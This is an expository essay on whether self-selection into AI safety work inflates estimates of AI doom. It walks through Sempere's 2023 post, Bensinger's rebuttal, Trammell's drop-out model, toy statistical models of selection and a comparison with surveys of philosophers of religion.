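# Whether self-selection into AI safety work inflates estimates of AI doom

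## Sempere's 2023 post and what it claims about selection

People who work to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually put the probability of a catastrophe higher than other people do. They may know more because they have studied the question. But the people who took up the work may also have been those who found the danger plausible from the start, in which case a high average within the field partly reflects who joined it. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something other than truth filters the people, arguments or estimates that one sees. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a version of this argument in January 2023, and people in and around the field have disputed it ever since.

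P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. According to the Wikipedia article *P(doom)*, the term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, and became prominent in 2023 after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some people use it to mean only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still had to explain this difference in September 2026. People also use different deadlines, so a figure is hard to interpret without its event and date.

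The AI safety field consists of people who work on reducing this risk, not AI researchers in general. Much of its public debate takes place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of its main causes. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and its regulars are the rationalists just mentioned. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was among the first organisations to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI's leaders hold some of the highest estimates of this risk in the field.

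### What Sempere argued

Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he started with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Most members were admitted for their records on public forecasting platforms, and a few are also superforecasters, meaning generalists with a top record on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. Others joined through social connections, which Samotsvety (2022) admitted skews the group a little towards effective altruism. Sempere was therefore familiar with the people he was criticising. He published the post on the EA Forum on 23 January 2023 and called it a "highly personal skepticism braindump". It has a vote score of 438, the highest of any post on his profile there.

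Sempere was arguing against confident predictions of doom. He gave 80% doom by 2070 as an example of an estimate that made him uneasy, and he thought figures of 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within present lifetimes were probably just wrong. He recalled meeting someone at a social event who put doom by 2070 at 96%. His own estimates were about 40% that advanced power-seeking AI becomes possible and financially feasible to build by 2070, and about 10% for doom, for which he gave no date. If the second figure also runs to 2070, and if doom requires systems of that kind, the two figures imply roughly a one in four chance of doom once such systems are feasible. Sempere still considered the risk important, and he doubted that the gap between his estimate and the higher ones mattered much in practice, though it made him a little more interested in other dangers and in protections, such as bunkers,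 that would help against several of them.

Sempere had three grounds for the lower number. One, which has nothing to do with selection, is that he distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed grew out of work that began in the 2000s, when people pictured a dangerous AI as an idealised planner with a goal written into it. He was unsure which of the old worries (alien values, a drive for world domination, self-improvement) carry over to systems produced by deep learning. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be a great danger, but thought little followed from this about the systems of the next few decades. He also leaned towards seeing doom as conjunctive, meaning that several things all have to go wrong, so their probabilities are multiplied and the result is smaller. Joe Carlsmith had broken the risk into steps in this way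 in a report on power-seeking AI, and Nate Soares of MIRI had answered that the method is biased towards low results. Sempere would have split his probability between the two views, and was bothered by the social pressure to treat Soares' answer as having settled the matter. He compared the situation with the case for taxing land value. The argument that such a tax distorts nobody's decisions looks sound, but someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that step can introduce inefficiency.

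Sempere also argued that the arguments themselves were subject to selection, because a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had spent as much effort looking for arguments against.

Sempere's remaining argument concerned community dynamics. He had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field lives, often raise their estimates afterwards, and he suspected that social incentives explained much of the change. Drawing on his time at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran until 2019, he thought that taking people out of their ordinary lives for a while makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. He also quoted a CFAR co-founder, who had by then left the organisation, alleging that its workshops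 had a half-hidden purpose of frightening people about AI and recruiting them. This testimony comes from a few people about a few institutions, and Sempere called it a personal update that he did not necessarily expect to generalise. He also passed on an ESPR instructor's point that the camp had since split from CFAR and tried to correct the problem.

He also acknowledged that putting a feeling of unease into words can turn into rationalising it, and that the post mixes contentious points with obvious ones. He was largely reacting to a worldview he had picked up between 2016 and 2019, had "imperfectly digested", and thought perhaps nobody still held. More seriously, he wondered whether he had argued himself into a position where no one else's arguments could move him. He also noted that the AI safety community could easily put a few weeks into rebutting what he had written in a few days,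 in which case the same selection effect would work against his own post.

### Whether he has changed his mind

Sempere does not seem to have published a new estimate of AI doom since then. None of his EA Forum posts up to October 2025 has a title that suggests a revision, but he has moved most of his writing to his own site.

The nearest thing to an update of Sempere's 10% is a set of forecasts from October 2024, which he contributed to and wrote up. The question on AI asked for the probability that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. Samotsvety (2024) listed six answers without names: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. A plain average would have been about 17%, but the group averages in log-odds, which gave 9.7%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and averaging or shifting probabilities on this scale keeps them between 0 and 1. The step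 from 1% to 2% is as long on this scale as the step from 35% to 52%, so the two lowest forecasts lower the aggregate a lot. The event is also far milder than doom. A war fought with an AI-designed weapon would count, and humanity would survive most of the outcomes that would resolve the question yes. Because of this, and because the aggregate belongs to the group, the result doesn't show that Sempere's 10% held steady.

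Sempere's later remarks suggest that he is still sceptical, though he doesn't put a number on it. In November 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that some people badly want particular threat models in AI to be right and bend the evidence to fit. Two months earlier, on the subject of losing control to AI, he wrote that "Paraguay does not rule the world, and yet it does fine". If he means this seriously, he would not count some outcomes that other people count as doom, so his p(doom) is a slightly different quantity from theirs. His professional forecasting has turned to shorter horizons. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, the newsletter of a risk-monitoring team he runs, reported a 14% chance of a cyberattack or cyber campaign causing over $15 billion in damage within a year.

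### Four things under one name

Sempere's heading referred to selection effects "at the level of arguments", and his main complaint under it was about which arguments people had put effort into. This is narrower than a common summary of the post, that estimates of doom are high because only people who expect doom go into AI safety. Self-selection of people, where those who find AI risk plausible at the outset join the field and the rest go elsewhere, comes in through a discussion among Samotsvety members that he quoted at length. One of them compared the field to religious apologetics and suggested that people who find the case absurd on first hearing do not stay to rebut it. In that discussion, self-selection leads to a lopsided set of arguments. Sempere noted that other members had raised counterpoints, but said that the selection argument still struck him as powerful.

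People on both sides have since used "selection effects" for at least four different things, which would leave different traces.

If selection inflates estimates of AI doom, people who join the field should already give higher estimates when they arrive. Samotsvety's forecasts of September 2022 offer limited evidence on this, because the group worried about in-group bias and computed a separate figure for members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group. All eleven forecasters together gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. The five who had not been highly engaged gave 14%. Those five put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 slightly higher than the whole group did, at 86% against 81%, so their lower takeover estimate did not come from doubting that the technology would arrive. However, five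 people is a very small sample, and someone deep in effective altruism before 2022 had probably read more about AI risk as well as being more disposed to believe in it, so the figures cannot separate the effect of reading from that of disposition.

The arguments a field develops can be skewed even if its membership is not, and vice versa. A field that hired at random but paid its staff only to look for dangers would produce a one-sided literature. If a field were instead full of early believers who published every objection they could think of, its staff would lean one way but its literature would not. When a MIRI employee disputed the point in the comments, Sempere replied that nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". He also denied accusing anyone of hiding counterarguments, saying that the imbalance could be collective even if every individual behaved honestly.

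Estimates can also be skewed by whose views get reported. The Axios explainer gives a range from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Both are well known and have quotable views, and neither was chosen as part of a sample. Surveys face a less obvious version of this problem called non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. Either distortion could exist even if the field had recruited evenly from people of all views.

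The last of the four is how members' views change after they join. This is social influence, and calling it selection is confusing because the same people are present before and after, with different opinions. Sempere's main example is the Bay Area observation, which is hard to interpret. People who move there hear more arguments as well as feeling more pressure, and people whose estimates are already rising have more reason to move.

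### When selection becomes a bias

Every field selects its members, but this usually doesn't bias the field's conclusions. People become volcanologists because they like volcanoes, which has no obvious effect on their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt. Selection is more of a problem in AI safety because a high estimate of the risk is itself a reason to join the field.

Selection into a group does not by itself make anybody wrong. Suppose a thousand people hear the case for AI risk. A hundred of them put the probability of doom at 30% and the other nine hundred put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. The hundred then take jobs in AI safety, which is a reasonable response to their worry. No one has changed their mind, so the average is still 4.8%. The error comes when an outsider polls the field, hears 30%, and takes this for what an ordinary person would conclude after studying the question.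 Members of the field can make the same error by counting their colleagues' agreement as independent confirmation.

The same figures of 30% and 2% could have a different history, though. Perhaps the hundred started at 2% like everybody else, took the jobs because the technical problems were interesting, and moved to 30% as they learned more. An outsider would then be right to defer to them. The two stories differ in the knowledge share, k, which is the fraction of the gap between the field's estimates and other people's that comes from knowing more, not from prior disposition. It is 0 in the first story and 1 in the second, and the figures are compatible with either. Asking people in the AI industry might help if their impressions came only from working with the systems, but Sempere suspected that the safety community had already influenced many of them.

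Selection of arguments biases even readers who ignore everyone's estimates and weigh only the reasons, because they can weigh only the reasons that somebody has worked out. Sempere responded by discounting evidence according to its type. He wrote in the comments that empirical results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but that weak or fuzzy arguments would move him much less.

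## The case that self-selection inflates estimates of doom

Sempere's post linked to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on how most of the people who engage with a claim can end up believing it, whether or not it is true. Trammell imagines people coming across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hearing a first round of arguments for it. Each person judges the strength of the arguments with a random error that averages out to zero across people. Those who are unimpressed leave, while the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round of arguments in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, but the people who left never heard the later arguments.

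Trammell thought the problem was worse when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people start on a ten-step argument, 80% of listeners accept each step, and accepting one step has no bearing on accepting another. 200 people drop out at the first step and 160 at the second. Only 134 reach the tenth, of whom 107 accept it and believe the conclusion.

| Step | People who reach it | Share of them who end up believing |
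|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 4 | 512 | 21% |
| 7 | 262 | 41% |
| 8 | 210 | 51% |
| 10 | 134 | 80% |

Of the 134 people who reach the last step and so know the argument best, 80% agree with it. But if a random sample heard all ten steps, only about 11% would accept them all, and the average listener would reject two. Each of the 893 sceptics stopped at a step that most people accept, so their objections look weak individually. Believers can therefore correctly say that most people who have studied the matter agree with them, and that most people would reject any given sceptic's objection. Both claims would also hold if the conclusion were true and the sceptics were mistaken, so agreement among those who reach the end is weak evidence either way.

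The result in this example depends heavily on people accepting or rejecting each step independently of the others. If the same 200 people rejected every step and the other 800 accepted every step, then 80% of the population would accept the whole chain, and polling only those people would not be very misleading. Reactions to AI risk probably lie somewhere in between, because someone who doubts that AI systems will have dangerous goals is also more likely than average to doubt that they could take over. The result also depends on the number of steps. One of the breakdowns that Sempere suggested to Samotsvety has four: AI keeps advancing, the advances cause social problems, these lead to a great catastrophe, and eventually humanity goes extinct. If 80% of people accepted each step independently, 41% would accept all four.

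### How far self-selection can move an average

People who give a p(doom) are not simply believers or unbelievers, so it helps to redo the exercise with numbers. Convert everyone's estimate to log-odds, and suppose that the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that only people above some threshold t join the field, and that above t the chance of joining doesn't depend on the estimate. The members' average is then

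μ + σ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (t − μ)/σ.

Here a is how far the threshold lies above the population mean, in standard deviations. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve's area to the left of a. So 1 − Φ(a) is the share of people whose estimates are high enough for them to join.

Suppose a population's median estimate is 5%, so μ is −2.94, and σ is 1.5, so about two-thirds of people fall between 1% and 19%. If nobody below 10% joins, t is −2.20 and a is 0.50. Then φ(a) is 0.352 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.309, so the members' average log-odds is −2.94 + 1.5 × 0.352/0.309, or about −1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. The members' median is lower, at about 19%, because a few very high estimates pull the average up. That median is still nearly four times the population's, even though nobody in this example has learned anything and the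 knowledge share k is therefore zero.

The members also agree with each other more than the population does. The standard deviation of their log-odds is about 0.78, roughly half the population's, because the threshold excludes the lower estimates. An outsider could easily mistake this agreement for experts converging on an answer.

All of these inputs are invented, and the result is moderately sensitive to them. The members' median is 15% with σ at 1 and 25% with σ at 2. A sharp threshold is also unrealistic, since plenty of people take jobs in AI safety for the technical problems or the salary. In a gentler version, the chance of joining is proportional to a person's odds of doom, p/(1−p), so someone with twice the odds is twice as likely to join. The members' log-odds then have the same spread as the population's but a mean that is σ² higher, which makes the members' median 33%, compared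 with 5% for the population. If it takes four times the odds to make someone twice as likely to join, the members' median is only 14%. Fairly ordinary amounts of self-selection could therefore triple the field's typical estimate or raise it considerably more. The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure whether this has happened.

### Apologists and philosophers of religion

The Samotsvety discussion that likened the field to religious apologetics was more about how self-selection affects the arguments. It also mentioned libertarians and Marxists alongside Christian apologists, who defend Christian belief by argument. People in these groups often sincerely feel that they win every debate, because they have answers to all the common objections while their opponents have never heard the group's strongest arguments. One forecaster thought that even a fair-minded person who ended up in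 such a group would get this impression, because there are many more full-time apologists than full-time critics of apologetics. The forecaster who brought up Thomas Aquinas' five proofs of God's existence took a while to understand them, and then a while longer to see why they fail.

*[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, has a similar story. The blogger found Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* so persuasive that looking for rebuttals hardly seemed worthwhile. The blogger then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct. Checking the arguments directly is the natural way to correct for hearing only one side, but it works much better for a non-specialist when somebody has already written the opposing case.

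The comparison with apologists is weakened by the fact that true views attract the same kind of following, as was conceded in the Samotsvety discussion. Defenders of evolution built a large online archive of answers to creationists, and they were right. So a lopsided literature removes one reason for believing in AI risk, the believers' own report that the merits clearly favour their side once one looks, but it doesn't count against the risk itself. The forecaster who made this point thought it would be more informative to ask whether people move towards one side as they become better informed, and whether that side's supporters seem to reason better.

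So it matters who leaves. The examples in the discussion were neuroscientists who doubted that adding layers to a neural network would produce the relevant abilities, machine learning engineers who thought progress was slow, and policy people who expected AI to be basically safe by default. AI's progress since early 2023 has badly weakened the neuroscientists' and engineers' objections, though not the policy people's. The forecaster admitted that if somebody pressed such people for their arguments, the arguments probably wouldn't be very good and people in the field would have replies. If the doubters had spent years developing those arguments full-time, their case might be much more competitive. Even the field's recognised sceptics, such as the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, think AI is a very big deal, which suggests that the whole debate is far from ordinary informed opinion.

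Philosophy of religion is a useful comparison because surveys have measured its specialists' views. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 67% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. Among philosophers of religion, 69.5% favoured theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a philosophical convert to theism. Excluding other answers, specialists in religion were 61 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour theism. The largest gap the survey found between specialists and non-specialists in any other field was about 30 points. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, because many people have firm views on God before they study philosophy of religion, while few have firm views on the metaphysics of properties before they study it.

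De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 43.9% gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had gone from belief to unbelief and thirteen the other way. Changes of mind had therefore slightly reduced the number of believers, so the theist majority must have been mostly due to who entered the field.

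But I don't think the survey settles the matter, even for philosophy of religion. De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and blogs, relied on self-reports, and included changes of belief that happened before people specialised. The starting groups also differed in size. Among those who now call themselves theists, atheists or agnostics, her counts imply that 86 started as believers, of whom 12 (14%) left, and 32 started as unbelievers, of whom 11 (34%) converted. A theist could say that the arguments persuade unbelievers, but an atheist could answer that people who convert to theism are more likely to take up philosophy of religion afterwards. The figures fit both explanations, and estimating k in AI safety runs into the same problem.

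*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* defends the opposite reading, that philosophers of religion are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments most closely. The essay also gives reasons to distrust the 19%. If undergraduates see philosophy as hostile to religion, believers will tend to leave it, and the profession will become more secular even if no one has refuted their beliefs. This seems right, and it applies to AI too. People outside AI safety also chose their fields, so their lower estimates are not a neutral baseline.

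De Cruz doubts that self-selection alone should make a specialist change their mind. A Christian who realises that their upbringing drew them to the subject has learned nothing about whether their arguments are good. She is more worried about positions that nobody has examined. She compares this to someone who picks the best of three possible answers in a puzzle book with pages torn out, then finds an undamaged copy with thirty. They should become less confident, even if they judged the three fairly. In AI safety, the missing answers would be sceptical arguments that nobody has stayed long enough to develop. Her conclusion about self-selection concerns what a member of the field should believe, so it doesn't help an outsider who polls the members.

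### Objections that nobody adds up

Sempere had heard some people who are very worried about AI say that they can convince anyone, but only one at a time, because each newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case for worry. He saw this as a problem. Each sceptic raises one objection with somebody who knows the whole field's replies, and loses the argument, so nobody ever weighs the objections together against the case.

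Objections that keep only a little force after being answered can still add up to a lot. Suppose there are ten independent objections, and that after hearing the standard reply to each, a reasonable person should still cut the odds of doom by a fifth. Starting from 50%, a sceptic who knows one objection should end at 44%, which feels like losing the argument. Someone who knows all ten should end at about 10%. Reasons for worry add up in the same way, so Sempere proposed collecting the evidence on both sides and weighing it all at once. He suspected that selection affects which evidence comes to light as well as which arguments people start with.

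The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn pointed out on Twitter a further consequence of Trammell's model. If an early step is weak, fewer people get far enough to criticise the later ones. In the ten-step example, 693 people drop out between the second step and the tenth. If the first step persuades only 20% of people instead of 80%, that number falls to 173, even though the later steps are no better. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee scams, in which an implausible opening email filters out people who would have caused trouble later. The filtering need not be deliberate. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer people bother to read the work closely and the lack of rebuttals then makes the argument look strong.

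Self-selection probably mattered more for the field's founders than for people joining now. When MIRI and others began work in the 2000s, many people would have rejected the idea that machines might soon reason as well as humans, and so would never have considered the arguments about goals and control. That idea is much easier to accept today, so newcomers are less strongly selected. But they inherit some of the arguments that the earlier group developed with few critics around.

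1a3orn has also written an essay on "undefeatable" arguments for doom. *against doom and pause ai*, a blog post that collects writing by the field's critics, summarises the essay as holding that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. The post endorses the essay's point that having many arguments is no merit. That point follows from the selection argument, since a community that works on one side of a question for twenty years will have a long list of arguments whether or not it is right. But the number of arguments does matter if they describe separate ways for things to go wrong. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance of at least one. The claim about memes is harder to assess, because a catchy idea can also be correct.

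### What happens after people join

Sempere suspected that social incentives in the Bay Area would affect people after they had selected into AI safety work. He thought leaders there might equate arguments for high risk and for advanced AI arriving soon with being rational, which would reward people for being persuaded by such arguments and for coming up with more of them.

This explanation depends on the incentive. If people only moved towards their colleagues' average, high estimates would fall as low ones rose, and the group would agree more without becoming more worried. For the average to rise, people have to gain more respect for high estimates than for low ones, or people with low estimates have to leave. Moving towards the average would by itself raise the estimates of newcomers who start below it, so the rise Sempere noticed doesn't show that the average itself is rising.

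The field's estimates also influence people outside it. A commenter on Sempere's post who works at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, put the existential risk from AI this century at around 5%. They reached this figure partly by giving some weight to the much higher estimates of people who know a great deal about AI. If selection inflates those higher estimates, it also inflates the 5% somewhat, and comparing the field with people like this commenter would understate the effect of selection.

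## The case that selection matters little or pushes estimates down

The longest reply to Sempere's post came from Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI. Bensinger agreed that selection effects exist but thought they were minor. He thought intellectual circles probably produce more arguments against AI risk than for it. He also thought Sempere was wrong to dismiss a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people alive today. He considered the case for extremely high risk very strong, though he was much less sure about the timing.

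### How much is left to find

Bensinger's main point was that people had already been arguing about AI risk for decades by 2023, and he thought a lot of effort had gone into both sides. Even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons to worry as reasons to relax, he wrote, the imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

A toy model helps show when this works. Suppose each side has a fixed stock of arguments, and x units of effort uncover a share 1 − e^(−x) of them, so each further unit finds less than the one before. At first the sceptics put in 0.1 units and the worriers 1, which uncovers about 10% of the sceptics' arguments and 63% of the worriers'. Later the totals reach 3 and 30. The ratio of effort is still ten to one, but the sceptics now know 95% of their arguments and the worriers practically all of theirs, so the imbalance in known arguments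 has almost gone.

This argument only works if sceptics have put in a lot of effort in absolute terms, and Bensinger's description of that effort casts some doubt on the argument. He suspected that people had spent more effort looking for arguments against AI risk than for it, but that the search for arguments against it was shallower, the kind that wins a water-cooler conversation or fills a newspaper column. Decades of shallow effort might keep turning up the same easy objections, which is fairly close to Sempere's complaint.

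New arguments also appear as AI changes. One commenter on Sempere's post recommended the work of Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who had studied the problem closely and put the chance of doom at about 5%, and said Pope had lowered their own estimate a lot. Another said the same of shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values that Pope helped to develop. So after some twenty years, people were still finding sceptical arguments strong enough to change insiders' minds, which counts against Bensinger's claim that few arguments remain to be explored. But the insiders' willingness to change their minds supports his other claim, that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than religious apologists do.

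Bensinger added that anyone can judge the available arguments directly. That is good advice, but it doesn't help with any arguments that are missing, so his reply depends mostly on the claim about the field's age.

### Bensinger's list of reasons for optimism

Sempere replied that there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to pay people for arguing against MIRI. Bensinger took this to mean that MIRI publishes only arguments for doom, and pointed to a list of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic, which he had written for friends in 2018 and published in late 2021. It has sixteen reasons, plus two that he redacted. Among the reasons are that humanity has a good record on technical problems, that a single project could solve this one without worldwide cooperation, and that there are computer security experts who might work on it. Bensinger warned that the list was itself filtered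 evidence, and said that he had become somewhat more pessimistic since writing it.

Another commenter objected that this was one post against a much larger body of MIRI writing that emphasises the risk. Bensinger answered that counting posts is the wrong test, because people who sincerely think the risk is very high will mostly write about why. He warned that Sempere could end up distrusting worried people whatever they published. If they publish mostly arguments for doom, Sempere can suspect them of withholding arguments against it, and if they publish equal numbers on each side, he can conclude that they don't really believe the risk is high. Bensinger thought that a reader needs some model of the people arguing and what influences them.

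Sempere repeated that a group's views can be skewed without anyone being dishonest, just as medieval thinkers produced many proofs of God's existence without conspiring. He could accept that people with a high p(doom) are sincere without feeling he had to defer to them.

The list is decent evidence that Bensinger, at least, wasn't hiding reasons for hope. But it doesn't answer Sempere's complaint, which was about which arguments people have had the time and motivation to develop. The list also fits that complaint rather well. Almost every item is a reason to think that people will solve the alignment problem (getting a very capable AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), and none is a developed argument that the problem doesn't exist or that AI will be safe by default. In Trammell's drop-out model, we would expect those arguments from the people who left early, and a member of MIRI is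 unlikely to supply them.

### An organisation founded to speed up AI

Bensinger's best evidence against self-selection was MIRI's own history. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than humans. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the organisation shifted most of its research to that problem.

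As Bensinger told it, this went against MIRI's interests, because its social circle consisted of transhumanists and libertarians who expected technology to make everything better and gave people credit for optimism. The investor Peter Thiel, its first big donor, had supported it as a group of techno-optimists and stopped within a few years because he found it too gloomy. Bensinger doubted that MIRI had more money in 2023 than it would have had as an optimistic organisation, and said nobody there had foreseen the arrival of large funders worried about AI. Thiel's later views at least fit this account. Gizmodo reported that in a September 2025 lecture he described this century's Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

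Yudkowsky started out expecting the opposite of doom, which is a problem for the simplest version of the self-selection story, in which the field's founders expected doom from the start. But he already believed that machines would become smarter than people and that this would matter enormously, which most people in 2000 would have rejected. The founders were therefore unusual in accepting one premise of the argument for doom, and they later changed their minds about another.

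Choosing MIRI as the example also introduces some selection. Many technology enthusiasts around 2000 were interested in advanced AI. Those who stayed enthusiastic did not found the AI safety field, so nobody mentions them when discussing why its members are worried. How much Yudkowsky's change of mind should count depends partly on how many people with similar starting views looked at the same arguments and did not change their minds.

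### Who stays in machine learning

Bensinger thought the most important selection effect was in machine learning (ML), the field that produces modern AI, and that it pushed estimates down. ML researchers have financial and social reasons to say their work isn't dangerous. They can sound moderate by admitting to some small risks, or avoid the subject. They also greatly outnumber people in AI safety, and are the experts an intelligent outsider would most naturally ask.

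Career choices push the same way. People who think AI may kill everyone often avoid capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, or leave it for safety work. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that only the safety community calls this "capabilities research" and that everyone else calls it AI research. By encouraging worried people to stay out of it, the community helps create a field whose researchers agree that AI risk isn't a real problem.

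Suppose 10,000 AI researchers have the same mix of views as the thousand people in the earlier example, with 1,000 at 30%, the other 9,000 at 2%, and an average of 4.8%. If 300 of the worried researchers move to AI safety, the average among those who remain falls to 4.0%, while the 300 who left have an average of 30%. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from the unusual composition of the small one. If 900 of the worried researchers leave or never enter, the average in AI research falls to 2.3%. The median is 2% throughout. Selection therefore lowers estimates in ML, but it takes a lot of selection to lower them much, whereas a little is enough to raise the average in a small field. A modest bias in ML could still mislead the public more if far more people defer to ML researchers than to the safety field.

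A commenter on Sempere's post saw the lack of concern in industry as evidence that the safety field is wrong. The commenter argued that Google's engineers are very able and that Google finds out whether they are good at their jobs, whereas success in AI safety is much more subjective. Self-selection weakens this argument, since an engineer who expected catastrophe would have a strong reason not to work on AI at Google. Also, the feedback Google's engineers get is on building systems that work, which is a different skill from judging what much more powerful systems would do.

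Knowledge may still explain part of the difference. Another LessWrong commenter, who put doom at about 5%, agreed that selection affects both sides but thought many standard arguments for doom appeal mainly to people who know little about deep learning or neuroscience. The commenter's evidence was a short list of well-known people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the programmer John Carmack, whose estimates mostly had to be inferred from their words and actions. Others in the thread disputed the pattern, and a few hand-picked examples can't settle it. If the commenter is right, though, some of the gap comes from the ML researchers knowing more, and the knowledge share k has to allow for knowledge on both sides.

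### Forecasters, money and status

A forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock helped run found superforecasters far less worried about AI than specialists were. In an EA Forum thread about the results, a commenter accepted that people who put the chance of doom below 1% might never become AI safety researchers, but argued that the same reasoning applies to forecasters. Forecasters who came to think the risk was above 1% might already have left for AI safety, which would lower the average estimate among those who stayed.

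This symmetry argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on how many people left, and nobody in the thread had a figure. If the five most worried people in a group of a hundred leave, the median moves by only two or three places in the ranking, so a few departures could not produce a large gap between medians. Superforecasters also earn the title for past results and can keep it after changing jobs, so a forecaster who moves into AI safety may still be in the sample.

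Some good forecasters are worried. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists Samotsvety's Eli Lifland at 35%. When someone in the Tetlock thread said they knew several excellent forecasters with high estimates, another commenter replied sarcastically that perhaps their sampling was better than Tetlock's. The reply was fair, because the forecasters someone knows through effective altruism are not a random sample either.

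Commenters in the thread also disagreed about incentives. One claimed that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger. The person who had made the symmetry argument was baffled, and said that AI safety research wouldn't make a list of the top thousand careers for becoming rich and famous. The reply was that safety researchers' job security and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Someone else doubted the claim about job security, because people in these organisations have skills that other employers want, but found the claim about status more plausible.

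These commenters were partly talking about different stages of a career. If the pay is unremarkable, few people will join the field for the money. But people already in it may still lose their funding or reputation if the danger turns out to be small, and this could affect what they believe without affecting who joined. Bensinger's own account of effective altruism allows for a similar effect. He thought that by 2023 the movement's leaders and largest funders were worried enough about AI to create financial and social rewards for looking similarly worried. In his view, the most comfortable position was a medium-sized estimate, high enough to count as taking the risk seriously but lower than MIRI's. Such an incentive would raise low estimates and lower very high ones.

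It is also easy to find an incentive for any conclusion. One participant in the thread observed that AI developers gain from playing down the risk, and that people who work on nuclear war or climate change could face the same accusation as AI safety researchers. Bensinger thought that academics mostly have a reason to ignore AI doom, because papers on it are hard to publish in top journals. A commenter on Sempere's post thought that academics can make a name for themselves by listing everything that could go wrong with a new technology, citing the philosophical literature on self-driving cars. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of how much the incentive changes people's estimates.

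### Arguments that people keep to themselves

A 2023 post on the EA Forum described how some alarming arguments are kept out of public view. Some of the best arguments for a high p(doom) might be recipes: they would list a few particular problems that someone could solve and combine to build an AI that kills everyone, and show that doing so is easier than people think. Anyone who had such an argument would have a good reason not to publish it. People who rely on the public debate would then see a case for doom that lacks some of its strongest arguments.

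The post added that people would have died sooner in worlds where such arguments had circulated for longer, so survivors should expect to find themselves in a world where the arguments are rare. This can matter only if publishing the recipe would have quickly led to catastrophe, which seems doubtful for most of the period so far, when nobody had the computing power to follow it.

Secret arguments are hard to weigh because outsiders can't check whether they exist or are any good. If they exist, people in the field would probably have higher estimates than their published arguments seem to justify. Self-selection would produce the same mismatch, so a reader who notices it can't tell which of the two is the cause.

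### What a selection argument can show

Bensinger thought it trivial that selection effects exist, because every widespread claim is subject to some. For example, people probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt their ability to judge either kind. He thought that when a debate has plenty of advocates on both sides, selection is usually a reason to spend a few more minutes looking for the other side's arguments.

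Selection arguments apply to every specialism, but with very different force. Sempere agreed with a commenter who said that such arguments are a fairly general reason to be more sceptical than a view's keenest advocates, and that experiments can make them irrelevant. He gave the example of Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, where the experimental support is so overwhelming that the dynamics of the community hardly matter. No experiment can show in advance whether AI will cause human extinction. Sempere suggested nuclear war as a partial parallel, since people widely accept that it could cause annihilation without having seen it happen. But by the time that belief was common, people had seen what a single bomb does to a city.

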